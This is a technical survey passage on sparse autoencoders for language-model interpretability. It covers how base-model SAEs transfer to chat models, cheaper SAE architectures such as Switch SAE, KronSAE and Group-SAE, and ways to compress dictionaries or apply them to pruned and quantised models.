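SAEs trained on a base model mostly work on its chat version, by the usual measures. *Llama Scope* (2024) applied SAEs trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the chat version. Replacing the residual stream at layer 15 with its reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 0.162 in the base model and by only 0.090 in the chat model, at the same L0. The paper cautions that this doesn't make the SAE a better fit for the chat model, because the chat tasks it used may be less sensitive to errors. *DLM-Scope* (2026) made a more direct comparison on Dream-7B,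 a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In the chat version, SAEs trained on the base and chat versions performed almost identically at five depths and differed only at the deepest layer.

However, an average over many tokens can hide poor reconstruction of something specific to chat. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found similar losses for base and chat SAEs on a Gemma chat model. It then tested how well each SAE reconstructed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed directions was 0.98 for the chat SAE and 0.86 for the base SAE, which correspond to errors of about 11 and 31 degrees. The paper calls the difference slight, but it is a good reason not to rely on the base SAE when studying refusal.

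In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind finetunes the base-model SAE on the chat model, using prompts from public conversation datasets and answers generated by the Gemma models. This speeds up convergence and lets researchers compare each latent directly with its counterpart in the base-model SAE. Other groups train SAEs from scratch on chat models and choose different text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* uses only educational web pages, while Liu and colleagues use about 35% conversations, 64% ordinary pre-training text and 1% examples of misaligned behaviour.

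Google DeepMind gives no figure for the saving. The nearest figure comes from *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which replaces the activation function in existing SAEs with a learned ratio of two polynomials, then finetunes them on the same subject model. This took 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the original training budget, and about 22 minutes on one RTX 5090 graphics card for Gemma 2 2B. Adapting an SAE to a chat model may take more, because the model's activations have changed.

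## Reducing the cost of each training step

With sparse kernels, the encoder accounts for most of the computation in a training step. Encoding takes $n \times d$ multiplications per token, while decoding takes only $k \times d$. For an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries, encoding a token takes 151 million multiplications, and decoding it with 64 active latents takes about 147,000.

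Researchers have attacked this cost in several ways, which save different things:

- Fewer operations per token make each training step faster.
- Fewer stored parameters reduce the memory for weights, gradients and optimiser state.
- Fewer dictionaries mean fewer training runs, although each step costs as much as before.

Claims about efficiency often don't distinguish between saving arithmetic and saving memory. An SAE can do a tenth of the arithmetic of another and still need as much memory for its weights.

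### Switch SAEs

Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer consists of many separate networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this to SAEs. Their Switch SAE consists of $N$ small TopK SAEs, the experts, and a router that sends each activation to one of them:

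$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}})\big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, p_i(x)$$

$$E_i(x) = W_i^{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_i^{\text{enc}}x), \qquad \hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The router matrix has one row per expert, and the softmax turns its $N$ scores into probabilities. Choosing the expert with the highest probability is a discrete step, so it provides no gradient for training the router. Multiplying the chosen expert's output by its probability $p_{i^*}$ provides one, because the error then depends smoothly on $p_{i^*}$.

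The router could learn to send nearly everything to a few experts, so the loss has an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of the batch that goes to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. The term equals 1 if the load is even and $N$ if the router sends every activation to the same expert with probability 1.

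At six operations per token for each parameter in use, the training costs with $n$ latents in total are

$$\text{TopK: } 6 \cdot 2nd, \qquad \text{Switch: } 6\left(dN + \frac{2nd}{N}\right).$$

The $dN$ term is the router's computation, which Mudide and colleagues treat as negligible. It usually is, but not at their most extreme setting, which splits 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small among 128 experts. Each expert has only 192 latents, so the router adds a third to the expert's computation, and the saving is 96-fold rather than the 128-fold they quote. Adding experts beyond $N = \sqrt{2n}$, about 222 here, increases the computation per step. The formula also assumes dense decoding. With sparse kernels the saving would be smaller, because the computation for decoding depends on $k$ and doesn't fall as $N$ grows.

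Mudide and colleagues compared Switch SAEs with ordinary SAEs at equal compute, giving each expert 24,576 latents, as many as an entire ordinary SAE. Switch SAEs with two, four and eight experts all reconstructed GPT-2 small's activations better than TopK, gated and ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and reconstruction improved with more experts. In separate scaling runs, Switch SAEs often matched the error of a TopK SAE using about a tenth of the compute.

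At equal width, Switch SAEs do slightly worse than TopK SAEs, though mostly better than ReLU and gated SAEs. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and eight experts, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.045 for the Switch SAE and 0.039 for TopK. The gap was larger for the outputs of attention and MLP layers. On the MLP output at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, FVU was 0.267 for the Switch SAE and 0.218 for TopK.

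### Duplicate latents

The loss at equal width probably comes from duplication. Only one expert processes each activation, so a feature that occurs in activations sent to five experts needs a latent in each of them. Any division of features among the experts leaves some duplication, because features in different groups sometimes occur together.

Mudide and colleagues counted a decoder column as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to another column was above 0.9. They found no duplicates in TopK SAEs, but 5% to 10% of columns in Switch SAEs were duplicates, with fewer at higher L0. Near-duplicates below that threshold were also more common in Switch SAEs. At equal compute, a language model could predict where latents fire about as well for Switch SAEs as for TopK SAEs. At equal width, the language model recognised more of the texts on which a latent fired for Switch SAEs but raised more false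 alarms, which Mudide and colleagues attributed to duplicates of frequent latents. Duplicates also make a dictionary harder to use, because someone who wants to suppress a concept has to find its latent in every expert.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) are much less positive about Switch SAEs in *Beyond Redundancy*. In their tests on GPT-2, a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents did no better than a TopK SAE with 768, which takes about the same compute. The size of the experts may explain the disagreement. Each expert had 768 latents in these tests, but 24,576 in the equal-compute comparison by Mudide and colleagues, so duplicates may have taken up a much larger share of the smaller experts.

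Xu and colleagues' remedy, Scale SAE, activates at least two experts per token and picks the $k$ largest scores across all of them. The experts are smaller to keep compute the same, for example two with 384 latents each or eight with 96. Different experts can then represent two features that occur together. They report 24% lower error and 99% less redundancy than earlier SAEs with experts. Most of the improvement came from activating the second expert.

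Scale SAE also splits each expert's encoder rows into their average and their deviations from it, and multiplies the deviations by a learned factor. This adds no expressive power, because an ordinary encoder could learn the same rows directly, so any benefit must come from easier training. It helped most with 16 active experts, where it reduced the error by 10.9% on average.

### Latents with their own small dictionaries

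*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses latents for routing, instead of a router that learns an arbitrary division of the activations. Each latent of an ordinary TopK SAE has a small SAE attached, which runs only when that latent is active. The small SAE works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and activates one sub-latent each time it runs. For instance, a latent for marriage had sub-latents for divorce and engagement.

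With 16,384 parents, 32 of them active, and 16 sub-latents in a four-dimensional subspace for each parent, the 262,144 sub-latents add less than 2% to the multiplications per token. They take up more memory, however, because the matrices that project into and out of the subspaces make the whole SAE about five times as large as the parents alone.

On Gemma 2 2B, a hierarchical SAE with 64 sub-latents per parent reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE that takes four times the compute, and it had less feature absorption. The comparison somewhat favours the hierarchical SAE, because each of its 32 active parents can also activate one sub-latent. Up to 64 latents can therefore be active per token, compared with 32 in the ordinary SAE.

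### KronSAE

KronSAE, introduced in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), sends every activation through the same encoder but builds its latents from shared parts. It has $h$ groups of latents, called heads. Each head has $m$ base components and $n$ extension components, and every pair of a base and an extension forms a latent. Since $n$ counts extensions here, $F = hmn$ denotes the width. Only the components need encoder rows, so the encoder has $h(m+n)$ rows.

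With $h = 4{,}096$ and $m = n = 4$, each head has 8 components and 16 latents. The whole SAE has 65,536 latents but only 32,768 encoder rows, so the encoder does half the multiplications. Total parameters fall by only a quarter because the decoder still has a separate column for each latent. The SAE combines the encoder outputs in pairs to compute 65,536 scores per token, so a straightforward implementation still needs as much memory for scores as before.

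If a base has score $u_i$ and an extension has score $v_j$, their latent has the value

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{u_i v_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This works like a logical AND, because a latent is nonzero only when both of its components are active. For example, suppose the base scores are 4 and −1 and the extension scores are 9 and 1. The first base's latents then have values of 6 and 2, and the second base's latents are zero. Taking the square root of the product keeps the values on the scale of the original scores. TopK then selects the largest values across all heads.

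A KronSAE encoder has $1/m + 1/n$ times as many rows as an ordinary encoder of the same width. The ratio is a half for $m = n = 4$ and a quarter for $m = n = 8$. For $m = 1$ it is above 1, so the KronSAE has a larger encoder than a TopK SAE. Kurochkin and colleagues describe KronSAE as on par with TopK at the early and late layers when $m = 1$, but the settings that save compute lose a little accuracy.

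KronSAE cut encoder operations by more than 40% and lost less than 1% of explained variance on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 to 65,536 latents and 250 million training tokens. For many of these comparisons, Kurochkin and colleagues report the best result across several choices of $h$ and $n$, which slightly favours KronSAE. The effect on explained variance also depends on the activation rule. At an L0 of 32, the factorised encoder raised explained variance from 0.809 to 0.814 with TopK but lowered it from 0.813 to 0.790 with JumpReLU.

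They present interpretability as the main benefit and the saving as a side benefit. With 16,384 latents and $m$ of at least 2, explanations predicted where latents fire at least as well as they did for the ordinary SAEs, and scores rose with $m$. Absorption also tended to be lower, and features split about as often.

### Do features come in pairs?

The pair structure is a real constraint. Suppose two features have the latents (base 1, extension 1) and (base 2, extension 2), and both are present. All four components are then active, so the latents for (base 1, extension 2) and (base 2, extension 1) get positive values too. TopK can't remove both of these and keep the intended two, because

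$$z_{11}\,z_{22} = z_{12}\,z_{21},$$

so at least one of the unwanted values is as large as the smaller of the intended ones. Features that often occur together must therefore share a component or belong to different heads.

Some evidence suggests that training arranges latents in a way that suits the data. Kurochkin and colleagues took pairs of latents from a TopK SAE that tend to fire together and looked for the KronSAE latents most correlated with each. The two matches were in the same head far more often than expected by chance. But latents in a head share components, so they tend to fire together whatever they represent. Even in an untrained KronSAE, correlations were higher within heads than between them, although training strengthened this pattern. In a synthetic test, KronSAE also recovered correlations between features better than TopK did, but the researchers had built those correlations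 in blocks that suit KronSAE's heads.

The components look less like concepts than the latents do. One base responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. It gave a latent for directional terms when combined with an extension for regions, which is a sensible intersection. But it also gave a latent for steroids and hormones when combined with an extension for specific names and abbreviations, and that is not a sensible intersection of the two. In another head, a base for decimal digits and proper nouns combined with an extension for geographic references to give a latent for Illinois.

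The pairing looks more like a compressed code than a way of building concepts from simpler ones. Two ambiguous signals can together identify one meaning without either being part of it, just as a row and a column identify a cell in a table. The pairs are still useful if the resulting latents are good, but a latent's two components aren't necessarily parts of its meaning.

### One dictionary for several layers

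Nearby layers of a transformer have similar residual streams, since each layer only adds to what is already there. This similarity allows layers to share an SAE. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes a single SAE for all layers, with each layer's activation as a separate training example. Training an SAE on a few similar layers is a compromise between this and training one for every layer.

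In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) train one SAE per group of layers. To form the groups, they measure the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers and repeatedly merge the closest groups. They choose the smallest number of groups that keeps the largest distance within each group, averaged over the groups, below 0.2. The last layer stays on its own. They train each group's SAE on 1 billion activations, each from a randomly chosen layer in the group.

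If producing the activations takes compute $A$ and training one SAE takes $T$, the total for $L$ layers falls from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$ when the layers are split into $G$ groups that each share one SAE. The saving was 42.5% for Pythia-160M with six groups, 53.3% for Pythia-410M with nine, and 53.7% for Pythia-1B with six. Grouping raised FVU by about 0.015. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation, next-token loss rose by about 0.6 percentage points more than with separate SAEs. Interpretability scores hardly changed, although Ghilardi and colleagues sampled only 64 latents from each SAE. Reconstruction was worst with a single SAE for all the layers.

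The same compute could train a narrower SAE at every layer. On Pythia-1B, these narrower SAEs had an FVU of 0.188 and raised the next-token loss by 8.1%, compared with 0.182 and 6.4% for the grouped SAEs. Evenly sized groups, chosen without measuring any angles, gave 0.189 and 6.6%, so sharing an SAE between layers seems to matter more for the model's predictions than the choice of groups. The comparison doesn't include full-width SAEs at every layer, each trained on fewer tokens.

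RouteSAE, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, picks a layer for each token. A router adds up the token's activations $x_i$ from several layers, computes a probability for each layer, and passes the most probable layer's activation to a shared TopK SAE:

$$p = \text{softmax}\Big(W_{\text{router}} \sum_i x_i\Big), \qquad x_{\text{route}} = p_{i^*}\,x_{i^*}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x_{\text{route}} - \hat{x}_{\text{route}}\|_2^2$$

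The router is meant to find the layer where a token's features are strongest, but the loss doesn't reward this directly. The router's top probability scales both the input and the target, so the router can also lower the error by making that probability smaller. This doesn't work in a Switch SAE, because the target is the unscaled activation.

Shi and colleagues trained RouteSAE, with 16,384 latents, on 100 million tokens of activations from layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and compared it with SAEs trained on layer 11 alone. At an L0 of 64, it had 22.5% more interpretable latents than the baseline and a 22.3% higher interpretability score, as rated by GPT-4o on a sample of 100 latents. Its normalised error was higher, at about 0.18 against 0.15 for TopK, but reconstructing activations from several layers is harder.

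Picking layers at random also gave higher interpretability scores than TopK, and sometimes a larger number of interpretable latents than RouteSAE, so much of the advantage comes from training on several layers, however they are chosen. The count of interpretable latents includes only those that fire above a fixed strength of 15, so it depends on the scale of an SAE's activations.

RouteSAE encodes each token at only one layer, so it doesn't fully replace a set of single-layer SAEs. It also has to read the activations of every layer in its range to train on one of them, which is a drawback when loading data is the bottleneck.

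### The methods side by side

The following table compares the methods on a dictionary of 65,536 latents for a residual stream with 2,304 entries. For the hierarchical SAE, the latents counted are the sub-latents.

| Method | Encoder multiplications per token | Parameters | Dictionaries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 151 million | 302 million | One per layer |
| Switch SAE, 8 experts | 19 million | 302 million | One per layer |
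| Hierarchical SAE, 4,096 parents with 16 sub-latents | 10 million | 95 million | One per layer |
| KronSAE, $m = n = 4$ | 75 million | 226 million | One per layer |
| Group-SAE | 151 million | 302 million | One per group of layers |
| RouteSAE | 151 million | 302 million | One per range of layers |

The hierarchical SAE appears to need the least compute in theory, but its sub-latents are the most restricted, since each can only refine its parent within a few dimensions. The measured results are harder to compare because each method was tested against a different baseline.

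| Method | Reconstruction | Interpretability | Largest subject model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch SAE | FVU of 0.045 against 0.039 at equal width | Similar at equal compute | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents |
| Scale SAE | 24% lower error than earlier SAEs with experts | Better than TopK and Switch | GPT-2 small, 24,576 latents |
| Hierarchical SAE | Matches an SAE with four times the compute | Less absorption | Gemma 2 2B, about 262,000 sub-latents |
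| KronSAE | Under 1% of explained variance lost | Equal or better for $m \ge 2$ | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents |
| Group-SAE | FVU about 0.015 higher | Nearly unchanged | Pythia-1B, 32,768 latents |
| RouteSAE | Error of 0.18 against 0.15, on a harder task | Higher, but random routing also helps | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 16,384 latents |

Some of the savings can be combined. Kurochkin and colleagues put their factorised encoder inside a Switch SAE with eight experts, and the combination matched the ordinary Switch SAE in most settings. Sharing a dictionary between layers should also work with a cheaper encoder.

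These tests all used subject models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer, while OpenAI and Anthropic trained their dictionaries of 16 and 34 million latents with ordinary dense encoders. Mudide and colleagues found that the disadvantage of Switch SAEs at equal width shrinks as dictionaries grow, and suggest it may become imperceptible in very large ones. They also expect large training runs to benefit most, since each expert could run on its own GPU.

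## Shrinking a dictionary to fewer latents

Most of the methods above make training cheaper but leave just as many latents to store and interpret. Compression makes the dictionary itself smaller while keeping as much as possible of what it does:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[D(x, \hat{x})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost} \le \text{budget}$$

$D$ is the damage done by replacing an activation with its reconstruction, and can be the squared error or the change in the subject model's output. The cost can be the number of latents, the number active on a token, or the number of bits. The choice of $D$ matters because squared error doesn't measure whether a particular property can still be predicted from the reconstruction, according to *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

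Compressing a dictionary does not change the language model. Pruning the model (setting some of its weights to zero) or quantising it (storing its weights with fewer bits) changes its activations, so an SAE trained on the original activations may no longer fit the new ones.

### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender transmits which one it is and how strongly it fires. With $n$ latents and $b$ bits per coefficient, a token takes at most about

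$$L_0\,(b + \log_2 n) \text{ bits.}$$

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit coefficients, this is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 entries directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, but avoids the SAE's 7% loss of variance. The SAE's decoder also has to be sent once, which takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per weight. The savings from the shorter code make up for this after about 39,000 tokens.

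A code with fewer active latents can take more bits. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together: "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three latents always have a lower L0. If the features are independent, though, they take 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.94 for the two latents. If the features occur together on 8% of tokens, the three latents take only 0.69 bits, so the split shortens the code.

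The extreme case is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible 128-token text, so that L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs. On images of handwritten digits, their SAE with the shortest code had latents for pen strokes, while sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits.

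### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several smaller dictionaries inside a large one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of sizes $M$ and require the first $m$ latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, for every $m$ in $M$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, v_i \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(x)$$

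The last term is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. The encoder runs once, and BatchTopK picks the active latents from the whole dictionary. The decoder then adds their contributions section by section, measuring the error after each.

The nested losses discourage absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. For example, if "starts with S" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "is the word *short*" has the direction $(0, 1)$, the token "short" has the activation $(1, 1)$. The dictionary has two latents, and the smaller dictionary inside it contains only the first.

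| Arrangement | Active latents on "short" | Error with the first latent only | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed: the second latent is $(1, 1)$ and the first stays off | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate: the latents are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary SAE is trained only on the error with both latents, which is zero in either arrangement, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption. The Matryoshka loss adds the two errors, which gives 2 for the absorbed arrangement and 1 for the separate one. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, keeping the latents separate gives a lower total loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.

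The first latent may not match the general feature exactly. If a tenth of the S tokens are "short", the single direction that best reconstructs S tokens tilts about 6 degrees towards "short". *HiPACE* (2026) gives a more formal version of the argument, with an extra assumption to make the smallest dictionary's latent line up with the general feature.

In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, including names. In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a female-names latent without such gaps.

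The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives these results at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |

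Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than the other SAEs, but at higher L0 the subject model predicts text about as well from their reconstructions as from the others'. They did better in tests that remove a concept by switching off its latents, and their automated interpretability scores were similar to those of BatchTopK. Some of the drop in absorption probably comes from the small size of the first dictionary, since narrow SAEs absorb less anyway, but Matryoshka SAEs provide this benefit while keeping the specific latents.

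Training the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer. Five separate SAEs of these sizes would have 118,784 latents in total, 81% more than the largest alone, so training one Matryoshka SAE probably takes less compute than training the set it replaces.

A Matryoshka SAE is the easiest kind to shrink after training, because you can keep the first 2,048 latents and delete the other 97%. Deleting them also lowers L0, since some of them are active on each token.

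### Distilling a core

The first section of a Matryoshka dictionary is small, but a new training run will fill it with somewhat different latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to find a core of latents that stay useful from run to run. Their paper appeared at the ICML 2026 conference as *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They start with the most important latents of an existing Matryoshka SAE and repeat the following cycle:

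1. Train a new Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens. The core latents contribute to every nested reconstruction, and BatchTopK applies only to the others, with an average of 320 active.
2. Score every latent in the smallest nested dictionary, which includes the core, by its effect on the subject model's next-token loss.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents whose scores add up to 90% of the total.
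4. Copy the encoder rows of these latents into a new SAE and freeze them. Everything else starts from scratch, including the biases and the whole decoder.

The score uses gradient × activation. For latent $j$ on token $u$, it is

$$\Big|\, a_{u,j}\; g_u \cdot \frac{v_j}{\|v_j\|} \Big| ,$$

where $a_{u,j}$ is the latent's strength and $g_u$ is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation. If the decoder column has length 1, this is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change without the latent. A latent's final score is the 99th percentile over a sample of tokens.

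After seven cycles, Martin-Linares and Ling kept the 197 latents (0.3% of the dictionary) that they had selected in both of the last two cycles. They then trained new SAEs at several values of L0 with these latents' encoder rows frozen.

On SAEBench, a standard suite of tests, the new SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures. The clearest gains were in absorption and in RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute, such as a city's country, can be changed without affecting the others. Automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 settings. The new SAEs have an advantage because their core latents don't count towards the sparsity limit, but a version in which they did count showed similar trends.

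The core could shorten the list of latents that people have to interpret again after each training run, though finding the core took seven full training runs. It does not replace the 65,536 latents with 197. The final SAEs are as wide as before, and training never requires the core to reconstruct anything alone. The 90% is a share of the scores within the smallest nested dictionary, not of everything the SAE contributes to the model's predictions.

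### Repeated selection and real features

A latent that is selected repeatedly is not necessarily a real feature of the subject model. Martin-Linares and Ling tested whether the core is at least useful by training an SAE with 197 random encoder rows in place of the core. During training, the random core latents almost stopped firing, while the distilled ones stayed in use.

That rules out the possibility that any frozen direction would work, but a random direction is a very weak baseline. A random choice of 197 latents from an ordinary trained SAE would be a much stronger baseline, because those latents would also have learned to detect something.

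The selections are also not independent. Each core latent's encoder row is copied into the next SAE, where the latent doesn't have to compete for a place among the active latents and takes part in every reconstruction. The other latents start from random values. A latent selected in both of the last two cycles has therefore kept its place once, under favourable conditions. It would be stronger evidence if several independently initialized SAEs learned the same 197 directions.

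The core also depends on the settings. In shorter trials with $k$ between 20 and 80, few latents lasted from one cycle to the next, and at $k = 640$ training collapsed. All the results come from one layer of one model. Even a perfectly stable latent might not represent a single thing, because a mixture of two features that often occur together could be just as useful and stable. Core latents can fairly be called reusable directions, but showing that they are real features would require evidence from outside the training procedure.

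### One SAE for several sparsity levels

Researchers often train the same dictionary several times with different values of $k$. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, replace these runs with one. Their loss, HierarchicalTopK, averages the error over every number of active latents up to $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2$$

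Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents on that token. A Matryoshka SAE nests latents by their fixed position in the dictionary, whereas this method, also called FlexSAE, nests them by strength, so the order changes from token to token. FlexSAE reduces the number of active latents but not the size of the dictionary.

Suppose a token needs three orthogonal latents with strengths 3, 2 and 1. The squared error is 5 with the first latent, 1 with the first two and 0 with all three, so the loss is their average, 2. The loss for ordinary TopK with $k = 3$ includes only the error with all three latents, so it doesn't reward a good reconstruction from one or two.

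On Gemma 2 2B, one FlexSAE with 65,536 latents and $k = 128$ matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at $k = 32$, 64 and 128. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, whereas the ordinary SAEs scored lower at 128. BatchTopK SAEs kept improving above the 128 active latents that the FlexSAE was trained for, and are the better choice in that range.

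Calculating the error at every eighth value of $j$ worked as well as calculating it at all of them. The full calculation is also cheap, because each reconstruction adds just one latent to the last. Balagansky and colleagues measured these times per training step:

| Method | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|
| TopK with OpenAI's kernels | 10.48 |
| TopK with the new kernels | 9.92 |
| FlexSAE with the new kernels | 10.05 |

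FlexSAE is reported to be faster than the original TopK, but the speedup comes from the kernels, which calculate the error while decoding. When TopK uses the same kernels, FlexSAE is 1.3% slower and uses the same amount of memory. The timings used batches of only 64 tokens, compared with about 8,000 in training. Even if the overhead is somewhat larger in practice, replacing three training runs with one clearly saves compute.

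### Pruning, merging and quantising an SAE

Removing latents that never fire does not change the reconstruction. In Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, it would remove about 65% of the latents. There is little published evidence on shrinking a dictionary further.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) pruned SAEs by setting individual weights to zero. On a pruned GPT-2 small, SAEs could lose up to 90% of their weights with only slightly higher error on the residual stream and MLP outputs, which suggests that many of the weights are redundant. But the zeros are scattered across the matrices, so the number of latents stays the same and ordinary dense multiplication takes as long as before.

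No published work seems to test merging near-duplicate latents within one language-model SAE. The closest experiment, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, swaps similar latents between two trained dictionaries without shrinking either.

If two columns have a cosine similarity of $c$, merging them into the direction halfway between them loses a fraction $(1 - c)/2$ of the squared strength whenever either fires alone. This is 5% at a similarity of 0.9 and 15% at 0.7. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that a typical GPT-2 cluster of similar columns has about twice as many latents as the dimensions needed for 80% of its variance. For Mistral-7B, the ratio was 1.67. Merging could therefore remove a fair number of latents from these clusters, but it would also erase the distinction between the contexts in which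 they fire.

Experiments on quantising SAE weights are just as hard to find. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume 8-bit coefficients in their calculation, but they don't round the encoder and decoder weights. Storing those weights in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the 604 MB size of a 65,536-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Rounding would probably do the most harm in the encoder, where a small error can push a score across a threshold or change which latents make the top $k$.

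### When the subject model is compressed

Gupte and colleagues also removed half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B. They used Wanda, a method that removes weights with a small product of size and typical input strength. They then compared the original SAE, two pruned versions of it and an SAE retrained on the pruned model. At layer 12 of the residual stream, the results were:

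| SAE | Variance explained | Next-token loss (3.125 without an SAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% | 3.234 |
| Original, 25% of weights removed | 86.7% | 3.219 |
| Original, 50% of weights removed | 82.8% | 3.297 |
| Retrained | 88.3% | 3.297 |

The old SAE still works without changes. Retraining it improves the reconstruction slightly but makes the model's predictions slightly worse. Gupte and colleagues conclude that pruning the SAE gives results comparable to retraining it. That is true here, but using the old SAE unchanged also gives comparable results. The small advantage in loss from removing 25% of the weights isn't evidence of a better fit, because all the losses in the table are multiples of 1/64 and the first two differ by 1/64, a single rounding step.

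Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) also found in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* that existing SAEs reconstruct the activations of pruned models well. They recommend Wanda over magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. For Gemma 3 1B, they report the SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average next-token loss.

| Pruning | Model's perplexity | SAE's FVU |
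|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 0.011 |
| Magnitude, 30% | 333 | 0.024 |
| Wanda, 30% | 822 | 0.016 |
| Wanda, 50% | 34,020 | 0.024 |

After Wanda pruning at 50%, the model has a perplexity of 34,020 and no longer works as a language model. The SAE still reconstructs its activations well, a result Borobia and colleagues call remarkable. Most of that score must come from something that survives the damage, perhaps a few directions with very large variance. Low FVU is therefore weak evidence that the latents still mean what they used to. On Gemma 2 2B, pruning half the weights with Wanda raised FVU from 0.267 to 0.373.

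To see which latents survive pruning, one study trained new SAEs on the original and pruned models and matched their decoder columns. Rare latents survived far more often than common ones. With 30% magnitude pruning on Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth.

Much of the match between latents may come from shared starting values, a simpler explanation than robust rare features. Fewer than 4% of latents matched between SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds. Often 50% to 80% matched between the original and lightly pruned models, but those comparisons appear to use the same seed. Rare latents stay closest to their starting values because they receive the fewest updates.

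Borobia and colleagues also switched off individual latents and found that those that survived influenced the output no more than those that didn't, with the two groups differing by at most 1.2%. However, the procedure replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. If they compared the result with the untouched model, the reconstruction error would be much larger than the effect of any one latent.

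Using a fixed SAE avoids the problem of random seeds. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through original and compressed models and checked whether each latent still fired in the same places. A latent survives if its activations in the two models have a correlation above 0.9. On Gemma 2 2B, 99% of latents survived 8-bit rounding of the model's weights, 81% survived 7-bit, 51% survived 6-bit and 12% survived 4-bit. At 6 bits, the other 49% were all blurred, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. Perplexity rose by only 4%, so a developer who checked only perplexity would probably miss the change.

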